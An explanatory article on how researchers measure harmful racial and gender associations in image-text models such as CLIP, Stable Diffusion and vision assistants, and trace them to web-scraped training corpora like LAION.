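# Tracing harmful associations in image-text models back to their web-scraped training data

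## How image-text models learn associations from scraped web data

Image-text models are machine-learning models trained on pictures paired with text. Some score how well a caption fits an image, some draw a picture from a written prompt, and some answer questions about a photograph in conversation. Most start from hundreds of millions or billions of pairs that automated programs copied from web pages, far more than anyone could read. The models learn the patterns in those pairs, including harmful ones. A model may place photographs of one ethnic group closer to the word "criminal" than photographs of another, or draw a sexualized figure when the prompt asked only for a woman. A learned link between a group of people and a demeaning, sexual, criminal or stereotyped idea is usually called a harmful association. The term also covers a tendency to produce unsafe images.

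The remedy for such a link depends on where it came from. If particular training pairs produced it, a developer could remove or reweight them and train the model again. Cleaning the corpus (the collection of pairs the model learned from) will not help much if the link came from something other than the training pairs.

### From a web page to a training pair

An image-text pair is one picture and one string of text. In scraped corpora the text is usually alt-text, a short description of an image that a web page's author puts in the page's code. Screen readers speak it aloud to blind users, and search engines index it. Authors write alt-text for those purposes rather than for training models, and the captions reflect this. When Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, searched their corpus for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset, the best match had the caption "sun snow dog".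 Other captions are product names or strings of search keywords. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* that alt-text also describes a picture as a whole. A word in the caption can therefore become associated with anyone in the picture.

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, built the two corpora that much of the tracing work relies on. LAION-400M appeared in 2021 with 400 million English image-text pairs. LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, followed in 2022 with 2.32 billion. Both derive from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2008. For LAION-5B, programs searched the archive's metadata for images with alt-text, estimated the language of each text and downloaded the images. They discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.

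The last and main filter used OpenAI's CLIP model, which turns an image or a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). A program computed the cosine similarity between each pair's image and text vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. LAION-400M kept English pairs that scored at least 0.3 (Schuhmann, 2021, *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*). The group lowered the cutoff to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en and used 0.26 for other languages. Schuhmann and colleagues report that even with these lower cutoffs, this step removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidate pairs.

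The cutoff tests only whether a text matches its image, so an insulting caption can pass. LAION tried to filter out illegal content but deliberately kept other offensive material, adding scores from automatic detectors so that users could decide for themselves. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports a higher rate of hateful alt-text in the larger corpus and suggests the looser cutoff as one possible reason, but does not test this explanation.

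The filter is itself a trained model, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) shows in its step-by-step account of the pipeline. OpenAI trained it on its own unpublished set of 400 million image-text pairs. If the filter already rated crime captions as a better fit for one group's faces, pairs combining the two would have passed the cutoff more easily. A model trained from scratch on LAION data may therefore inherit associations from a dataset that outsiders cannot search.

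### The CLIP loss

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow. Training it to predict only which caption belongs to which image was much more efficient. Each training batch contains N image-caption pairs (32,768 in their runs). The program computes the similarity of every image to every caption in the batch, which gives N correct combinations and N² − N incorrect ones. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the correct combinations relative to the rest.

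The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is for pair *i*:

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}\;-\;\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image *i* and caption *j*. The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption given the image, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the right image given the caption. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07 and let training adjust it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) writes the same loss without τ.

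A batch might contain three image-caption pairs: a head shot of a man from group A with "man arrested after robbery", a head shot of a man from group B with "man opens bakery", and a dog with "dog in the snow". If all nine similarities start at 0.20, the model gives each caption a probability of one third for each image, and the loss for every pair is about 2.2. A training step pulls the vector of the group A head shot toward the arrest caption and pushes it away from the other two. If the similarity between that head shot and the arrest caption reaches 0.30 while the similarities of mismatched pairs stay at 0.20, the probability of the right caption rises to about 0.68 and the loss for that pair falls to about 0.8.

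Suppose a training batch contains a photo of a dog and two head shots, one captioned with a robbery arrest and the other with a bakery. The dog is easy to match to its caption. The head shots are harder because neither shows a robbery or a bakery, so the image encoder can separate them only by other differences between the photographs, such as lighting, clothing or group appearance. Any of these would work in a single batch, but lighting and clothing vary over millions of batches. If arrest captions accompany group A more often than group B, group appearance remains a usable clue, and training moves the vectors for images of group A closer to those for captions containing "arrested". Because all images pass through the same encoder weights, each adjustment also shifts the vectors of other people who look like group A, including people who never appeared in the corpus. The text encoder shifts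 other captions containing "arrested" in the same way.

Proportions should therefore matter more than raw counts. If arrest captions were spread across both groups in proportion to their size, group appearance would not help the model pick the right caption, and the loss would not reinforce the link. The model could learn the link even if none of the captions were hateful and every one were an accurate line from a local newspaper.

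Newer encoders use a different training objective but still learn to match images with the text that accompanies them. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that classifies each combination of image and text separately as a match or not, instead of comparing captions against each other. The researchers trained it on WebLI, a Google corpus of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, and filtered the data to reduce demographic skews.

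### How a text-to-image generator learns

Most text-to-image generators use diffusion or a closely related method called flow matching. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which an autoencoder compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers. The training program adds random noise to that array, and a second network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy array and the caption. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise, removes the estimated noise step by step and decompresses the result.

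When a prompt such as "a picture of a sailor" doesn't specify the sailor's sex, a well-trained image generator will produce men and women in roughly the proportions found in its training data. If captions about sailors mostly accompany images of men, it will produce mostly male sailors. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open generator of this type, was trained on images from LAION-2B-en and two other subsets of LAION-5B.

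The caption reaches the noise-estimating network through a text encoder, which may have been trained on a different corpus. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with that network, but many later generators use one that someone else has already trained. Park and colleagues note that CLIP's text encoder is often used. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for building generators, uses the final internal vectors of pretrained language models. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator that gets its text features from Qwen2.5-VL, an assistant that reads images, on the grounds that such a model has already aligned language with vision. A harmful association in a generator may therefore be in the text encoder and come from data that the generator's developers never handled.

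Recent generators do not necessarily learn from alt-text. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes separate captioning schemes for ordinary pictures, text-heavy pages and diagrams, and filters applied to the raw data for unsafe images and CLIP similarity. A stereotyped word in such a caption may come from the captioning system rather than from whoever put the picture on the web.

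### How an assistant that reads images is put together

An assistant of this kind is a language model with a vision encoder attached. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, built about the simplest version possible. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small network called a projector converts each vector into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence. The team trained only the 50-million-parameter projector and left the 400-million-parameter encoder and the 743-billion-parameter language model, GLM-5.2, unchanged.

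Their measurements suggest that visual concepts come from the vision side of the model. A simple classifier applied to the projector's output separated the patches of an object from the background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all 78 layers of the language model added at most 0.03. This is good evidence about dogs on grass, the example they examine most closely, but weaker evidence about a judgment like "this man looks dangerous", which does not correspond to any visible object. The language model also contributes a lot without any picture. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions that come with images, GLM-5.2 answered 42.3% correctly without the images and 56.8% with them.

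Commercial developers train more of the parts and use more data. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, started from Google's SigLIP 2 encoder and its own Qwen3 language model. It first trained only the connecting layers, on about 67 billion tokens (units of text or image), and then trained all the parts together on roughly 2 trillion more. It then fine-tuned the model on worked examples, trained it to imitate stronger models and applied reinforcement learning. An earlier Qwen model had rewritten the captions for the web images in the training data, based on the original text.

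A harmful answer from Qwen3-VL could therefore come from the alt-text in WebLI, the text that trained Qwen3, Qwen's own image-text corpus, the captioning model's wording or the later tuning. Joint training makes these sources harder to separate, because the encoder's weights then reflect both Google's data and Qwen's. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL as its text encoder, so harmful associations in its images could come from any of these sources or from its own training images.

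Other assistants are built in similar ways. According to *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 joins a CLIP encoder to a language model and then learns from instructions that a GPT model wrote, while Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder and learns by imitating a larger model and from human feedback. For most of these systems, LAION is the wrong corpus to search, so finding nothing there does not rule out a source in their training data.

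### Presence, prediction and causation

Discussions of biased models often conflate three claims: that the corpus contains harmful material, that corpus statistics predict the model's behavior, and that the harmful material caused that behavior.

The presence of harmful content in the training data is the easiest thing to establish, and doing so doesn't require testing an image-text model. Researchers can scan the corpus or take a random sample, using human readers or a detector with a known error rate to identify harmful content. Birhane and colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier over 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, and found hateful text in both. This doesn't show that any model learned from those captions, because a slur that occurs a handful of times among two billion pairs may leave no measurable trace.

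Predicting a model's associations from its training data requires measuring the same concepts in the corpus and in the model, then fitting a relationship between the two sets of measurements. Ideally, the relationship also holds for concepts not used to fit it. Girrbach and colleagues did this for gender. For a long list of social roles, they counted how often captions mentioning each role accompany pictures of only women or only men, and compared the counts with the model's gender bias for that role. A linear fit explained about 60–70% of the variation in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. This figure describes differences between roles, not the share of the bias that LAION-400M produced. Counts from LAION-400M also explained 63–64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion, even though it was trained on subsets of LAION-5B. Scraped corpora are presumably similar enough that counts from one can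 predict bias in a model trained on another, so a good fit cannot identify which corpus is responsible.

The direct evidence that particular training examples cause an association comes from counterfactual retraining. The investigator removes or changes the suspected examples, retrains the model with everything else the same, and measures the association again. Because training is partly random, each version needs several runs, and the effect should be compared with that of removing the same number of other examples. Park and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with CLIP-style models and MS COCO, a set of photographs with handwritten captions. They removed the 400 training pairs that their attribution method ranked as most responsible for a given image-caption link, retrained ten times and averaged the results. This weakened the link far more than removing the 400 pairs most similar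 to it, so similarity was a poor guide to which pairs caused the link. The experiment tested ordinary links rather than harmful ones, and its training set was thousands of times smaller than LAION-400M.

Retraining can also understate the influence of the removed data. If many thousands of pairs teach the same link, removing a few hundred may have no measurable effect, even though those few hundred contributed as much as any others. For the head shots with arrest captions, an audit for hateful language would find nothing and a count would reveal the skew, but only training a model on data without the skew could show how much it contributed to the association.

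## Measuring the association and finding which part of the model carries it

A complaint such as "this model treats Black men as criminals" is too vague to trace. The investigator first has to turn it into a number that others can reproduce. This requires fixed sets of images and words, the groups to compare and a scoring rule. The investigator can then compare that number with counts from the corpus, and measure it again after retraining to see whether it has changed.

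### Labeling faces

The simplest measurement uses CLIP as a classifier. The investigator writes a list of labels, computes the similarity between each label's text vector and a photograph's image vector, and takes the closest label as the model's answer. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on that list.

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to OpenAI's CLIP with 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. The test used 14 ordinary labels, one for each combination of seven race categories and two genders, plus four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan") and three crime labels ("thief", "criminal", "suspicious person"). CLIP gave a non-human label to 14.4% of Black faces and to at most 7.6% of faces in any other group. It gave a crime label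 to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. By race, it gave a crime label to 24.9% of White faces, 24.4% of Indian faces, 16.4% of Black faces and 1.3% of East Asian faces.

The high rate for White faces may come from how poorly the other labels fit, rather than from a closer link between those faces and crime. CLIP chooses "criminal" only if it scores higher than every other label, including the correct one. If captions rarely mention that someone is white, the label "white man" may fit photographs of white men poorly, and CLIP will choose crime labels more often. The set of available labels can therefore change the results. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child", the share of 10- to 19-year-olds given a crime or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share for people in their thirties barely changed.

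Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, used face crops from Casual Conversations, a set of videos whose participants reported their own age and gender. The dataset's second version covers 5,567 people in seven countries. The possible labels were the 1,000 object names of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, plus "people" and "face". The team counted a result as harmful if at least three of the top five labels came from a list of 18 primates, "pig" and "cockroach". Averaged over the models, results were harmful for 72.9% of faces with the darkest skin type and 21.6% of faces with lighter skin. For BLIP-2, a newer model that joins an image encoder to a language model, the rates were 44.5% and 6.7%.

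The label list probably explains much of the high overall rate of harmful labels. Only two labels name a human, so at least three of the top five must name something else, and primates are a plausible match because they also have faces. The gap between skin tones is stronger evidence of a harmful association, because the models chose from the same labels for every face. Poor lighting in a few videos cannot explain all the harmful labels, since 245 people received them in all their videos. The gender results depended on the model. One CLIP model mislabeled 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 mislabeled 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men.

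Animal labels and crime labels need separate scores, because a single "harmful label" score can hide differences between them. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for building image-text corpora, repeats the FairFace test on models trained on its own filtered data. Those models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of any subgroup but still gave crime labels to many people.

### Embedding association tests

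An embedding association test compares similarities directly, so no label has to win. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of how readily people connect two ideas. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, give the version used for CLIP models. *X* and *Y* are sets of vectors for two groups of people, and *A* and *B* are sets of vectors for two contrasting concepts. For each person's vector *w*, the program computes how much closer it lies to *A* than to *B*:

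$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose *A* contains crime words such as "thief", *B* contains neutral words such as "neighbor", and each group has two photographs. The similarities in this table are invented.

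| Photograph | Mean similarity to crime words | Mean similarity to neutral words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Group 1, second | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Group 2, first | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Group 2, second | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.02 |

The group averages are 0.02 and −0.01, a difference of 0.03. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.021, so *d* is about 1.4. A positive value means group 1 is closer to crime than group 2. Ghate and colleagues treat 0.2 or more as a significant effect, but a real test needs far more than four photographs.

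Dividing by the standard deviation makes scores comparable across models but hides their absolute size. If every *s* in the table were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.4, although the model's behavior might hardly differ between the groups, so the raw difference is worth reporting too.

Ghate and colleagues used pleasant and unpleasant concepts in place of crime words, and represented both people and concepts with either pictures or text. The results depended heavily on which they used, and also on the particular examples. When the team switched to words and pictures that human raters had scored for pleasantness, the variance of the text-only results fell by about a third.

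### Counting people in generated images

For a text-to-image generator, the investigator writes a prompt that does not name a group, generates many images, labels the people in them and computes each group's share. Interpreting the shares requires a comparison prompt. If 80 of 100 images for "a criminal" show men, but so do 78 of 100 for "a person", the generator produces too few women in general. This is representation bias, a departure from a chosen target share, and is little evidence of association bias, which would tie crime to men in particular. With 100 images, the 80% share is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

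*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) applies this kind of count to video generators, using 42 verbs. It also reports the gender balance for the same verbs in WebVid-10M, a training set of video clips, so readers can compare model and data verb by verb.

Labeling the output is difficult. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) point out in *Bias Begets Bias* that a generated person has no actual gender or ethnicity. A label therefore records only how the figure looks to a person or a classifier, and classifiers have associations of their own. On one set of photographs of medical professionals, CLIP scored men 0.02 higher than women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". If a generator has a CLIP text encoder, an investigator who also uses CLIP to label its output may count the same association twice.

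### How the probe changes the answer

A face crop removes most clothing and background. A whole scene is closer to how people use these models, but it mixes the person with the surroundings. In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how much the surroundings can contribute to the association. They tested GLIP, a model that finds objects named in a text prompt, and recorded how often it reported objects that were not there. Summed over 66 kinds of object, the difference in error rates between photographs of men and of women was 1.434. To estimate how much difference chance alone produces, they randomly split the men's photographs, which gave 0.278, and the women's, which gave 0.359. Masking the people reduced the difference between men's and women's photographs only to 0.967. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the settings in which men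 and women appear.

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) found that even small changes unrelated to gender, such as shifting the hues of test images or masking random objects, can alter a measured gender bias.

Counterfactual images offer tighter control. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues used a Gemini image model to edit the faces in 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. They made ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five race categories and two genders, and kept the clothes, pose, lighting and background the same. They then showed five assistants two versions at a time and asked which person earned more, was more educated or seemed safer to approach. They showed each pair in both orders and kept only consistent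 answers.

The assistants tended to choose the male version for income and the female version for safety, so a "gender bias score" that averaged the two questions could be near zero and miss both effects. The image model used for the edits may add stereotyped details of its own, although the team checked and found that the results did not depend on simple editing errors.

The investigator can also use this control to decide what to look for in the corpus. If the gap remains when only the face changes, the relevant pairs probably show people from that group. If the gap disappears, the model may have learned about a uniform, a street or a style of photograph that often accompanies the group, and searching for captions about the group could miss the source.

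The choice of words matters just as much. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers ten categories of potentially biased words and, for each word, retrieves the FairFace faces that CLIP places closest to it. Searching separately for each word keeps labels from competing, and a broad list makes it less likely that an unexpected association is missed. The probability cutoff can matter too. When Agarwal and colleagues labeled portraits of members of Congress with occupations, the top labels at a 4% cutoff included "lawmaker" for both sexes, but at 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

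### Assistants that refuse to answer

Developers often tune assistants to avoid guessing personal traits from a photograph, which may protect users but makes direct tests of bias unreliable. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried prompts from four existing bias benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. The remaining answers are not a random sample, so a low bias score based on them is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

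A model can also give neutral answers and still have the association. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) gave four open assistants pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked to describe the person, three of the four almost always did so in gender-neutral terms. But when asked to guess male or female, all four answered "male" for 88–97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports a similar result for a text-only Llama model, where tuning reduced explicit racial bias but strengthened the association of the word "black" with guilt and weapons.

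Forcing a guess about the person in a photograph does not work with an assistant that refuses to guess, so Hirota and colleagues gave it unrelated tasks instead. They attached a FairFace portrait with a note such as "I've attached my photo", then asked for something like a story about an imaginary person. They used a second language model to extract each character's job and other traits, without giving it the portrait or the user's group. If the assistant is unbiased, those traits should not depend on the user's race or gender. Two other tasks tested whether the user's group affected how technical the assistant's explanations of academic terms were and how accurate its exam answers were.

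The score is a total variation distance, which measures how far the actual split between groups is from an equal one, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 100 (maximum bias). None of the tested models refused these prompts, and all 20 assistants in the main experiment showed differences. GPT-4o, for example, tended to make characters mechanics for male users and nurses for female users. In stories, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race. The open models ranged from 21.4 to 48.0 for gender.

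A small score may not indicate bias, because even an unbiased model's outputs will rarely split exactly evenly in a finite sample. Randomly splitting one group, as Weng and colleagues did, would show how much of a score is noise. Scores on the three tasks had almost no correlation, so a model that scores low on exam questions may still tell stereotyped stories. Someone tracing a link with crime would need to test the model on stories or advice in which crime could plausibly come up.

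### Testing the components

After measuring the association, the investigator can check which part of the model produces it, most cleanly by testing one component at a time. In a CLIP model, an embedding association test that uses only pictures involves only the image encoder, one that uses only text involves only the text encoder, and one that compares pictures with words involves both.

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, studied the image encoder of a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. The model labeled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. The team looked for attention heads (small units that combine information from different parts of an image) whose output aligned with words for gender. They then replaced the output of four such heads with its average over all test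 images, which removed the information those heads contributed about each photograph. The share of female doctors labeled as nurses fell to 55.3%, and the share labeled correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%. Replacing four random heads from the same layers left the overall gender bias unchanged.

This is direct evidence that the image encoder carries part of the association, since the classifier contains no separate language model. The overall bias measure fell by only 5%, so the result does not show that the encoder carries all of it. The team also used that measure to choose the cutoffs for selecting heads, which may make the result look better than it is. The same method failed to locate age bias, so failing to find responsible heads does not rule out bias in the encoder.

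For a text-to-image generator, the text encoder is the first suspect. Kuchlous and colleagues trained a small diffusion model from scratch on images with equal numbers of men and women, but used a text encoder that placed "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". The generator still drew mostly female nurses and mostly male philosophers. The team also proved a bound that explains why this can happen:

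$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{nurse}},\,p_{\text{woman nurse}})\;\le\;\sqrt{T}\,L\,\lVert e(\text{nurse})-e(\text{woman nurse})\rVert$$

The left side is the total variation distance between the images the generator produces for the two prompts. On the right, *e* is the text encoder's vector, *T* is the length of the denoising process and *L* limits how sharply the denoising network's output can change with that vector. If the encoder gives two prompts nearly the same vector, the generator must produce nearly the same images. The vectors must be extremely close for the bound to guarantee much, so the training experiment is stronger evidence for real generators.

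In an assistant, the association may come from the language model. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute answers that override what a picture shows to the language model's statistical expectations, although they did not study groups of people. A simple check is to replace the photograph with a written description of the person and ask the same question. If the gap between groups remains, the language model can produce it without the image encoder.

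Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined a model's internal signals. For mostly female occupations, the model's female association grew stronger in the later layers when it was given only the occupations' names, but weakened there when it was given pictures. They conclude that the associations originate in the image encoder. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because image information also passes through the language model's layers, and the weakening happens late in that process. Their comparison of one model before and after instruction tuning is more informative for tracing, because a milder form of the pattern was already present before tuning, which points toward the earlier training data.

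An investigator can test one component while the whole assistant is running by replacing activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer. The investigator runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and saves the activations from the first. They then run the second input again, inserting the saved activations at one layer. If the answer moves toward the one the first input produced, that layer carries information that contributes to the difference between the two answers.

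Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked assistants whether a photograph contained, for example, a male nurse, then changed "male" to "female". They expressed a layer's contribution as a fraction of the total change:

$$\text{contribution}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,Y(1,M_1)-Y(1,M_0)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,Y(1,M_1)-Y(0,M_0)\,]}$$

*Y* is the model's preference for answering "yes". Its first argument is 0 for the original question and 1 for the changed one, and $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the layer's activations for those two questions. In practice, the team mixed in 40% of the original activations instead of replacing them completely. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the contribution reached 65% in the last language layer and about 35% in the image layers.

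These figures are weak evidence about the image encoder, because only a word in the question changed, not the photograph. A layer's contribution also poorly predicted how much the bias fell when the team weakened that layer. A better test for a visual association would keep the question fixed and use two photographs that differ only in the face. Marin-Llobet and colleagues came closer to this by adding a "female" direction, derived from images, to the activations for an ambiguous picture. The model's guess changed from male to female, while a random change of the same size had no such effect.

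Which part of the model carries the association determines which corpus to search. If a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-2B shows the gap by itself, the search should start with the image-text pairs in LAION-2B. If the gap appears when the user describes the person in words instead of supplying an image, the source is more likely to be the language model's training text or its tuning data. An investigator who searches a corpus before locating the association can easily be misled, because billions of image-text pairs will include crime captions paired with images of people from every large group. The search will turn up plausible examples even if the association came from somewhere else.

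## Getting the corpus and searching it for harmful material

After tracing an association to an image encoder such as CLIP's, a researcher needs the image-text pairs used to train it. For most well-known models, nobody outside the company can get them. OpenAI has kept the original CLIP's data private, and Google has not released WebLI. Birhane and colleagues say the data behind Google's ALIGN encoder is also unavailable, and object that the papers announcing such models conceal critical details about their data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), which audits a model LAION used to select attractive pictures, notes that developers have grown more cautious about disclosing their training data, so it is hard to tell how far current image generators rely on LAION.

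The main corpora open to outsiders are LAION's and CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that the DataComp team released in 2023. Both come from Common Crawl and overlap substantially (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025). They are still in use. For example, *MONET* (2026), a new open dataset for training image generators, includes some images from LAION-2B-en.

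These corpora are tables of image links and captions, and don't contain the images themselves. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of their hate audit, describes LAION-2B-en as 128 files totaling 321 GB. Each row gave an image's web address, caption, dimensions and license, a rating for unsafe content, and the CLIP similarity between image and caption. A single computer can search the captions in a dataset of that size, but to see the images, an investigator has to download each one from the website that hosts it.

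The investigator also needs to know which image-text pairs the developer used for training. A pair with an offensive caption cannot have directly affected the model if the developer left it out. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* reports that Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset that LAION's selection model chose.

### Links that stop working

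Web links stop working when sites close, move their files or block automated downloads. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues tried to download a random sample of 12.8 million CommonPool pairs. Every image had been available when the DataComp team assembled the corpus in March 2023, but 21.4% of the links now failed. Dead links caused 35.4% of the failures. In another 19.0%, the server refused access, although some of those images still opened in an ordinary browser. More than half of the failures, 1.5 million of 2.7 million, came from websites that returned no images at all. One of these sites, which had supplied 0.4% of CommonPool, now shows a login page.

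Hong and colleagues found that images do not disappear quite at random, so counts scaled up from the surviving images may be inaccurate. The missing images had slightly more detected faces and slightly higher CLIP similarity than the surviving ones. These average differences are small, but the loss of a whole site can matter more. If a site that published arrest photographs closed, most of the head shots behind a crime association could vanish at once. A text search would still find their captions in the table, but nobody could check who was in the pictures.

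A working link may also lead to a different picture from the one the model was trained on. In early 2023 LAION computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for every image in LAION-5B. An investigator who downloads an image today can compute its hash and discard the file if the hash differs from LAION's. This does not catch pictures that changed before LAION computed the hashes.

### What the law makes developers disclose

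Disclosure laws help a little with closed corpora. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A developer reports the number of training images as under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, or over 1 billion. It names every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public image data it used. It also lists the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped, with a shorter list for small companies.

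An investigator could learn from such a summary that a model was trained on LAION, or that an arrest-photo site was one of its larger sources. That would narrow the search considerably, but the investigator still couldn't carry it out, because developers need not disclose individual items or the proportions in which they mixed their sources. The template also has a gap that matters for recent image generators. Developers must name the AI models that produced synthetic training data, but not models that only enriched existing data. The European Commission gives text descriptions of images as an example of enrichment, so a developer whose captioning model rewrote every caption need not name that model in that part of the summary, even if it introduced the stereotype.

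Few developers had complied by early 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January and found five, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the five, a file published with Microsoft's Phi-4, may not have been intended as a summary. Only one covered an image generator, Bria 3.2, which its developer reported training only on licensed data. The researchers gave Bria's summary an A for usefulness, but the grade reflects how well Bria completed the template, which requires very little about licensed data. An investigator would learn almost nothing from the summary about what the training images show.

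On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

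California's training-data transparency law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data contain personal information. It does not require a list of individual items, so anyone who wants to read the captions is still limited to the open corpora.

### Searching by query

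Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe did an early audit of LAION-400M in 2021 by typing words into a search tool built on CLIP and looking at the pictures it returned. Many ordinary words for women brought up pornography. The audit needed no special computing resources, and it showed that the corpus contained explicit images and malign stereotypes.

This kind of search has two weaknesses as evidence about a corpus. First, it returns only the closest matches, so it doesn't show how common they are. A page of pornographic results could appear whether the corpus contains a hundred such images or a million. Second, the tool ranks pictures by their CLIP similarity to the query. If CLIP already associates a word for women with sexual images, it will put those images at the top even when the corpus contains many more harmless pictures with the same word in their captions, so the results partly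 reflect CLIP rather than the corpus. A plain text search of the captions avoids the second problem but misses pictures whose captions use other words. LAION's public search site has closed, but Hong and colleagues note that the code is still available to run locally.

### The Hate Content Rate

To get a rate, Birhane and colleagues drew their 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions at random, 100,000 from each of the 32 files of LAION-400M and the 128 files of LAION-2B-en. An open-source language tool called pysentimiento, trained to detect misogyny and racism, gave each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold *P*:

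$$\mathrm{HCR}_{\text{type}}(P)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(p_{\text{type},i}>P\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of sampled captions, $p_{\text{type},i}$ is the score of caption *i* for one type of speech, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A combined version counts a caption if any of its three scores exceeds the threshold.

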